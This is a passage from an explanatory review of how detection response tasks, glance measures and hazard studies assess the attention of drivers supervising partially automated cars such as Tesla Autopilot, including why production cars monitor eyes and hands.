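Stapel and colleagues had planned to track drivers' eyes in their Tesla study, partly to assess how well the drivers monitored the road. A power failure on the second day of testing corrupted the software, and the researchers obtained full recordings from only two people.

### Ratings before and after the task

Stapel and colleagues checked whether the DRT changed how drivers felt. Participants did the DRT only in the second half of each ten-minute drive. Before and after it, they rated aloud, from 1 to 9, how mentally demanding the driving was, how alert they were, and how much they trusted themselves or the automation.

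Average mental demand was 32.4 per cent of the nine-point scale without the DRT and 36.9 per cent with it, an increase of about a third of one step. Sleepiness and trust did not change significantly.

The researchers describe the increase in demand as measurable but small, and give a p-value of .027. But their test statistic (3.361, with 1 and 9 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about .10, so one of the figures must be wrong. A rough 95 per cent interval for the increase is −1 to 10 percentage points if the test statistic is correct, or about 1 to 8 if the p-value is correct. The degrees of freedom suggest that only ten or eleven of the sixteen drivers contributed to this test.

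Another problem is that the DRT always came second. On the Amsterdam ring road, participants drove one way without the DRT and performed the DRT on the way back, so the two ratings covered different traffic and junctions. The instructor in the passenger seat could also chat during the first five minutes but was not supposed to start a conversation during the DRT. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the second rating.

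The sleepiness result does not rule out an alerting effect. Participants drove in the daytime for only ten minutes per condition, so they may not have been drowsy enough for the tones to wake them. The reported averages also combine manual and automated driving, so they cannot show whether the DRT affected drivers more when they were supervising the automation. Such a difference would bias a comparison between manual and automated driving.

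The researchers argued that their drivers were not underloaded, partly because responses did not slow as the test went on. The estimated trend was 0.1 milliseconds per tone, or about 7 milliseconds over 72 tones, and was not significant. But responses would also have stayed level if the tones were keeping drivers alert. The larger effect of automation in heavy traffic is better evidence for their view, because an alerting effect would not obviously produce it.

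### Passengers, instructions and short drives

Even without the DRT, having an instructor or researcher in the passenger seat during a road experiment may keep a driver awake, and drivers who know they are being watched may supervise the automation more carefully. Stapel and colleagues acknowledge that conversation may have made their participants more alert and increased their workload, and that people driving alone may respond differently.

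Instructions probably matter as well. Stapel and colleagues reminded participants to watch the road and listed situations the automation might handle badly, including faint lane markings and unexpected behaviour by other traffic. Someone watching for these problems may have less attention left for the buzzer than an owner on a routine commute, so the slower responses in automated drives might reflect unusually careful supervision.

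These conditions could distort the results in opposite directions. Instructions to supervise carefully could increase how much workload slows responses, while having company and driving only briefly could reduce how much boredom slows them. We therefore cannot adjust the results to represent everyday driving just by adding or subtracting a few milliseconds.

Some of Stapel and colleagues' participants switched Autopilot off even when they had been assigned to use it. On the busy road, newcomers had it off for 9.8 per cent of the automated drive and owners for 5.2 per cent. On the quiet road, the figures were 1.9 and 0.7 per cent. The Utah commuters also tended to use automation less when driving was more demanding.

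Stapel and colleagues' results provide little evidence about the second hour of a night drive. All of their drives took place between 9:00 and 16:45, outside rush hour. They also interrupted each ten-minute condition halfway through to ask for spoken ratings, which could have roused a driver whose attention was fading.

### Designs that reveal the effect of the task

To test whether the DRT changes how drivers supervise the automation, researchers need manual and automated drives, each with and without the task. They also need a measure that works in all four conditions, such as a sleepiness rating. The ratings in the table are invented, and higher numbers mean sleepier drivers.

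| | Manual | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the DRT | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| With the DRT | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, automation makes drivers 2 points sleepier without the DRT but only 0.5 points sleepier with it, so a study that used the DRT in every drive would miss three-quarters of the effect. Researchers would need to vary the order of the four drives so that practice and tiredness did not consistently affect one condition more than another. They would also need about twice as many drivers to estimate the reduction from 2 to 0.5 points as precisely as either difference alone, if the four ratings vary independently.

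A further condition, in which drivers feel the same vibrations but do not respond to them, could help show whether the vibrations themselves or the task of responding keeps drivers alert. If these drivers stayed more alert than drivers without vibrations, the vibrations themselves would be rousing them. If drivers stayed alert only when they had to press the button, having something to do would be the more likely reason.

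Spacing the signals further apart should disturb the driver less, but it yields fewer responses. A signal every four seconds gives about 300 responses in a 20-minute drive, while one a minute gives 20. If a driver's response times have a standard deviation of 125 milliseconds, the random error in the average rises from about 7 milliseconds to 28. Drivers may also find it harder to stay ready for rare signals, so slower responses might come partly from the longer gaps between signals.

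Researchers could instead use the DRT in short bursts, for example two minutes at the start, middle and end of an hour, so that the driver supervises without it for most of the drive. The first few responses in each burst would best show the driver's state beforehand, because the task could already have made the driver more alert by the later ones. The study would need many drivers because each would provide so few responses.

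Passive measures, such as EEG, heart rate and video of the driver's eyes, require no response. Researchers can record them continuously and compare periods with and without the DRT. Sensors can still make drivers aware of being studied, and eye video shows where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

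## Do response times predict whether a driver will notice a hazard or take over in time?

DRT response times have not been shown to predict whether a driver will notice a hazard or take over in time. The main road studies of the DRT under partial automation did not stage hazards or takeovers, so they could not compare drivers' response times with how the same drivers handled these events. Studies of glances, hazard detection and takeovers suggest that a driver can respond promptly to the DRT signal and still be poorly prepared for an emergency.

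### From a button press to a takeover

If a partly automated car fails to detect a lorry that has stopped in its lane, the driver has to notice the lorry, realise that the car will not stop, and then brake or steer. To respond to a vibration in a detection response task, the driver only has to feel it and press a button.

| | DRT vibration | Hazard on the road | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Every 3 to 5 seconds | Rarely, and often without warning | When the driver sees a problem or the car asks |
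| What the driver must perceive | A buzz on the skin | Something that may be distant or out of view | The traffic, and what the car is doing |
| What the driver must decide | Nothing | Whether it is dangerous | Whether to act, and how |
| What the driver must do | Press a switch | Look in the right place | Steer or brake by the right amount |

A vibration reaches the driver's skin wherever the driver is looking, so the score can't show whether the driver would have seen the lorry.

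At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 28 metres every second. If the driver looks at a touchscreen for four seconds and a lorry comes into view one second into the glance, the car travels another 83 metres before the driver looks up. The detection task's motor will probably buzz once during the glance, and the driver may well press the switch within half a second. The 38-millisecond slowing that Stapel and colleagues found with Autopilot corresponds to about one metre of travel at this speed.

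A slower response to the DRT does not mean that braking is delayed by the same amount. In manual driving, extra mental load has slowed DRT responses without slowing drivers' braking for a car ahead.

### Similar scores, more time looking away

Biondi and Jajo measured both response times and glances in *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*. They tested 30 people from the University of Windsor in Canada, with an average age of 22, in a Tesla Model 3. Each participant drove on Highway 401 for about 40 minutes manually and 40 with Autopilot, with a vibrating motor near the left elbow. Trained coders recorded where the driver was looking in each frame of the video.

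| Measure | Manual | Automated | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRT response time | 551 ms | 541 ms | 0.33 |
| DRT hit rate | 93.8% | 91.1% | 0.52 |
| Total time looking away from the road | About 100 s | About 200 s | 181 |
| Longest glance at the touchscreen | About 2 s | About 4 s | 108 |

A Bayes factor above 1 here favours a difference between the modes, and one below 1 favours no difference. The glance data were more than a hundred times as probable if automation changed where drivers looked than if it did not. With automation, drivers' time looking away rose from about 4 per cent of the drive to 8 per cent, and for some drivers it exceeded 16 per cent.

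The evidence that DRT scores stayed the same is much weaker. The observed response times were only about three times as probable if Autopilot made no difference as if it made one, and the hit rates only about twice as probable. The share of vibrations that drivers missed was 2.7 percentage points higher with Autopilot on, or about 16 more misses in a 40-minute drive with 600 vibrations. According to the University of Windsor's *Drivers tune out in semi-autonomous vehicles, UWindsor researcher finds*, Biondi said that some participants began to doze off with Autopilot on. An average over 30 people and 40 minutes could easily hide a few such episodes.

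Even if looking away slowed drivers' responses, the extra glances would probably raise the average response time too little to detect. Suppose drivers took 100 milliseconds longer to answer each vibration that arrived while they were looking away. They spent an extra 4 per cent of the time looking away, so the average would rise by only 4 milliseconds.

Drivers may have made some of the glances to supervise the automation. The Model 3's touchscreen shows the automation's status as well as the entertainment controls, so an attentive driver has reason to check it. The touchscreen accounted for at least half of the extra time drivers spent looking away. However, four seconds is a long time to look when checking the automation's status.

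The experiment may also understate how much people look away on ordinary journeys. Biondi and Jajo told participants not to use the touchscreen or their phones, and a researcher sat in the car throughout. But the participants were young and mostly new to the car, so the display may have attracted more glances than it would after a few months.

Several participants said that the car became jerky around roadworks and had trouble detecting the lane markings. One admitted not paying full attention when this happened. *The Distraction Potential of Driving a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Biondi, Sahoo and Jajo, 2025) compared drivers' glances before, during and after a construction zone. Drivers looked at the touchscreen more with the automation on, and they did not look at the road more when they entered the construction zone. Their measured workload did not differ with the automation on or off,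 or between the three stretches of road.

Roadworks demand more care than open motorway, so drivers who responded to that demand should have had a higher workload. The flat score in the second result could mean that drivers coped easily, that they did not adapt, or that the measure missed the change. Their glances make it more plausible that they did not adapt, at least when the automation was on.

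### Glances and non-driving tasks in other studies

Vasta and Biondi pooled studies of drivers' workload, gaze and non-driving tasks. A negative value in the table means drivers looked away more, or did more non-driving tasks, with partial automation on.

| Behaviour | Standardised mean change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |
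| Non-driving tasks, simulators only | −0.756 | −1.034 to −0.479 |
| Non-driving tasks, on the road only | −0.109 | −0.288 to 0.071 |

The change in glances is about four times as large as the change in behavioural measures of workload (−0.132), which were nearly all DRT response times. The glance result is based on 37 results from 17 groups of participants, and did not differ significantly between road and simulator studies. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in these results, though the size of the effect varied a good deal between studies.

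They also found that with automation on, drivers looked more at instrument panels (−0.655) and at other places away from the road (−0.395). Checking the car's displays therefore can't account for the whole change.

The result for non-driving tasks is less certain. Most of the overall effect came from the only three groups of participants tested in simulators. On the road, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias.

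However, drivers in some of the road studies could not act freely, because researchers sat beside them or restricted phone use. Longer studies of everyday driving found mixed results. In research by Dunn and colleagues that Vasta and Biondi include, one group of 30 drivers did more visual and manual tasks with partial automation on, but a second group of 120 did not.

Drivers can also take in the scene while looking away from the road. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, placed ten billboards with familiar company logos along each of two simulated drives. Twenty-seven people drove for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They were more likely to look at the billboards during the automated drive and to recognise the logos afterwards.

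These drivers had plenty of attention to give, but some of it went to advertisements. A driver like this could respond quickly to a vibration because supervising takes up so little attention, so a good score might have little to do with safety. The experiment did not include hazards, though, so it does not show that the people who remembered the most logos would have missed a stopped car.

Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment with the opposite pattern. Drivers talking on a mobile phone looked at billboards as often as drivers who were not, but recognised fewer of them later. Gaze tracking alone would not have shown that they took in less, whereas a DRT usually detects the mental load of a conversation.

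### Watching for hazards over time

Some researchers replace the buzzer with events on the road. For example, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), a simulator study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, participants watched for hazards that the automation would fail to detect. As the drive went on, they detected fewer of the hazards and took longer to respond to those they detected.

A later study by Greenlee and DeLucia found the same kind of decline. Even in the first 10 minutes, drivers detected at best about 88 per cent of the hazards, according to Rice Magazine's *Attention drivers*. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), DeLucia suggests that people may become complacent once they are used to the car driving.

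Neither of those findings shows that automation causes the decline, because people may also become worse at spotting hazards during a long manual drive. Greenlee and colleagues compared manual driving with partial automation in a 2022 simulator study. Participants pressed a button when a stopped vehicle was dangerously in their lane and did nothing when it had stopped safely. According to a summary by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, performance did not change over time in manual driving, but with partial automation participants increasingly pressed for vehicles that posed no danger and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

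Wrong presses are informative because people can miss a hazard for two different reasons. They may have become less able to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones, or they may want to be more certain before they press. Researchers separate these with two quantities from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

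The false-alarm rate is the share of safe vehicles for which the person presses. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. A higher criterion means the person is more reluctant to press. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
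| Start of the drive | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if less able to tell them apart | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, if more reluctant to press | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |

The hit rate falls to 80 per cent in both of the later cases, so only the false alarms show whether the driver has lost the ability to judge the scene. A standard DRT can't provide this information, because the driver is supposed to respond to every vibration.

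In *Boring But Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) assigned 117 people to three groups, who watched a 45-minute driving video that imitated partial automation and identified hazardous vehicles. Over the session, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. Their sensitivity fell and their criterion shifted. The study had no manual drive for comparison, and participants could not take control of the car, so the results apply only to watching the road.

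One group also did an occasional driving-related task, another did an unrelated task, and the third had no added task. The decline was smallest in the group with the unrelated task. Mishler and Chen concluded that both tired attention and disengagement contribute to the decline, and suggested that short, infrequent breaks with another activity might help.

This result suggests that non-driving tasks are not always harmful. A brief activity might restore a bored driver's attention, although a long look at a phone still takes the driver's eyes off the road. The result also makes it more plausible that the DRT keeps drivers alert while they supervise the automation, but its buzzer sounds every few seconds, whereas Mishler and Chen have infrequent breaks in mind.

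Researchers can't place dangerous vehicles in front of participants on real roads, so they need a harmless substitute. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Acclimatizing to automation*, used bridges. Nine test drivers followed another car along a motorway in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, for 32 minutes in each direction. During one of the two drives, they were asked to press a button as they approached each bridge they would pass under, and they did so for 88 per cent of them.

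The bridge task requires drivers to look ahead, so it comes closer to supervising than responding to a vibration does. But bridges are large, harmless and visible from far away, so a driver could spot every one and still miss debris on the road. A missed press could also mean that a driver saw the bridge but forgot to respond, and that driver might have responded well to a stopped car. There was no manual drive for comparison, so we can't tell whether automation caused any of the misses. With nine drivers, the 88 per cent is also a rough estimate.

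Participants' heart rates and workload ratings fell over time, which Heikoop and colleagues concluded was because drivers were getting used to the car and the experiment. The drivers rated their workload at an average of only 19 per cent of the scale, but they still missed about one bridge in eight. Low workload evidently does not guarantee that a driver will respond to everything in view.

In both the hazard studies and the DRT studies, performance has tended to decline more over time with automation than in manual driving. This is some evidence that both declines reflect the same loss of alertness. It doesn't show that the drivers whose DRT responses slow most also miss the most hazards, because the studies mostly tested different people.

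Hit rates for the two tasks are harder to compare. With automation on, drivers responded to 91 to 95 per cent of vibrations in the studies by Biondi and Jajo and by Lohani and colleagues, but detected at most 88 per cent of hazards in Greenlee and DeLucia's study. The difference could be due to the visibility of the hazards, the simulator or the participants as much as to attention. Participants in hazard studies expect hazards and meet far more of them than drivers do on the road. McWilliams and Ward note that rare signals make a decline in vigilance more likely, so drivers may do worse when real emergencies are months apart.

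### Response times and takeovers

In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) studied how drivers respond with and without a takeover request from the car, in experiments on a test track and on public roads. The experiments used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls the car while participants experience it as automated.

On the test track, some participants supervising a highly reliable system crashed into an object that the car did not avoid. When the car drove without supervision and issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. Drivers knew from the request that they were now responsible. Supervising drivers were responsible throughout, but after a long period without errors they may have expected the car to avoid the object.

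A driver's speed on a DRT would not reveal such an expectation, because a driver who mistakenly expects the car to brake might be calm and quick to press the button. That driver can see an obstacle, have ample spare capacity, and still wait for the car to act.

Pipkorn also argues that a single response time is too narrow a measure of a takeover. After a request, drivers looked at the instruments, put their hands on the wheel, switched the automation off and moved their feet to the pedals, in an order that varied between people. For up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road less than in manual driving. A driver could therefore take the wheel within two seconds and still know little about the traffic. Researchers also need to measure the quality of the takeover, such as how sharply the driver steers or how close the car comes to a collision.

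Körber, Weißgerber and colleagues tested whether simpler tasks could predict takeovers. Twenty-three people did a multitasking test and a simple reaction test, then spent about 38 minutes in a highly automated car on a motorway, where they did a visual search task and had to take over five times. In the first two takeover situations, people who did better on the multitasking test had different takeover times from those who did worse, even after accounting for reaction time. The relationship weakened from the third situation onwards.

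The reaction test resembles the DRT, since both require a quick response to a simple signal. But participants took it before the drive, so it measured their usual speed rather than their state just before a takeover. Multitasking ability also explained some differences in takeover performance that reaction time did not. Switching well between activities may matter more in a first takeover than pressing a button quickly, though practice may then reduce this advantage.

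With only 23 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a weaker but useful relationship in the later situations could have gone undetected.

Researchers often measure workload during takeovers without detection response tasks. In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the NASA-TLX questionnaire and pupil size. Thirty-seven drivers each took control 16 times in a simulator after looking for mistakes in a text, chatting, texting or only monitoring. Participants rated their workload lowest after monitoring, but their pupils were larger after monitoring and chatting than after the two text tasks. Because the two measures ranked the same activities so differently, neither is an obvious substitute for measuring readiness to take over.

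A direct test would need DRT scores from the minutes before a hazard or takeover, and a measure of how well the same driver then responded. Such a study would have to be fairly large, because measurement error weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the DRT × reliability of the takeover measure)

In Lohani and colleagues' data, response times with automation on had a reliability of 0.69. A single takeover depends heavily on chance, such as where the driver was looking at that moment. If its reliability were only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two would appear as about 0.23, and researchers would need about 150 drivers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Repeating the takeover would make the measure more reliable, but drivers would start to expect it.

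A correlation across drivers between DRT response times and takeover performance could also reflect age or general reaction speed. To use the DRT as a warning sign, researchers would need to show that individual drivers take over worse when their responses are slower than their own usual level.

### Evidence on crashes

DRT scores are even less closely related to crashes. ISO warns that a score has no direct relationship to crash risk, and crash records for partly automated cars do not include drivers' response times from before the crash.

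Crash records are hard to interpret even on their own. Biondi and Jajo cite figures from NHTSA, which received reports of 392 crashes in about 11 months, up to May 2022. Teslas accounted for 273 and Hondas for 90. NHTSA did not adjust the figures for the number of cars on the road, and manufacturers may have gathered the data in different ways, so the counts do not show which cars crash more often or whether automation raises the risk.

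Investigations of individual crashes give more detail about what drivers were doing. The US National Transportation Safety Board has listed inattention and poor monitoring of the automation among the probable causes of several crashes. Pipkorn notes that drivers in such cases had often kept their hands off the wheel for long periods. These findings concern disengagement from driving, and a disengaged driver could still respond normally to the vibration in a detection response task.

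Crashes are too rare for an ordinary DRT study to predict. If drivers crashed once every million kilometres and drove 15,000 kilometres a year, a group of 71 people, as in Lohani and colleagues' study, would have about one crash a year between them. To record 100 crashes in a year, researchers would have to give the DRT to more than 6,600 drivers. They could study near misses instead, but would have to show that near misses and crashes have the same causes.

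Safety guidance makes clearer use of glances than of response times. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices limit a single glance away from the road to 2 seconds and the total glance time for a task to 12 seconds. Vasta and Biondi point out that these limits apply to tasks during manual driving and may not suit automation. A two-second glance could be less dangerous when the car is steering well, or more dangerous if the driver is slower to recognise that something has gone wrong.

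### Why cars monitor eyes and hands

A car that used the DRT to monitor its driver would have to buzz about 900 times an hour. Few people would accept this on a daily commute. The car would also need many responses to detect a real change, and the danger might have passed by then. A camera can detect a long glance away from the road within a few seconds and requires no response from the driver.

Where drivers look and where their hands are also relate directly to what they may have to do. A driver who is looking down can't see a hazard ahead, and one whose hands are off the wheel needs longer to steer. Head position helps when sunglasses or poor light hide the eyes. Cameras can also detect long eye closures, which are a more direct sign of sleep than a slow button press.

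European rules and ratings follow this approach and do not rely on periodic button presses. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, including partial automation. It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement through the hands and the direction of the eyes or head, and to escalate its warnings if the driver stays disengaged. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, gives credit for systems that track the eyes and head to detect distraction and drowsiness.

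At Level 3, it matters more whether the driver is awake than whether they are watching the road. According to Pipkorn, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond to a takeover request.

Attention reminders seem necessary during partial automation. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, cite research in which drivers supervising a car that gave no reminders looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time.

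A prompt response to a car's reminder can be misleading in the same way as a prompt response to the DRT. *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, followed 14 people for their first month with Autopilot. They learned to answer the car's reminders faster, so fewer of the warnings escalated, but they also spent more time on non-driving activities and looking away from the road. They had learned how the sequence of warnings worked and used the time between them for other things.

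These drivers improved if judged by response time alone. A DRT could mislead in the same way if experienced drivers got good at responding to the buzzer while watching the road less. The size of the change is uncertain because there were only 14 drivers, but the example shows why a monitoring system needs to record what drivers do between prompts.

Cameras can also miss distraction, because a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, as in the phone experiment with billboards. The DRT is therefore still useful for designing and testing cars, even though it is unsuitable for everyday monitoring. For example, engineers could use it to compare two voice assistants while drivers supervise the automation. If drivers watched the road equally with both but responded 100 milliseconds more slowly with one, that assistant would probably be taking up more of their attention.

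Researchers could also use the DRT to check a company's claim that its new camera system can recognise mental distraction from small changes in eye movement. Drivers could do the n-back task with their eyes on the road while researchers compare the system's estimates with DRT scores. Researchers would still need to include hazards in the test to find out whether either measure predicts a late takeover.
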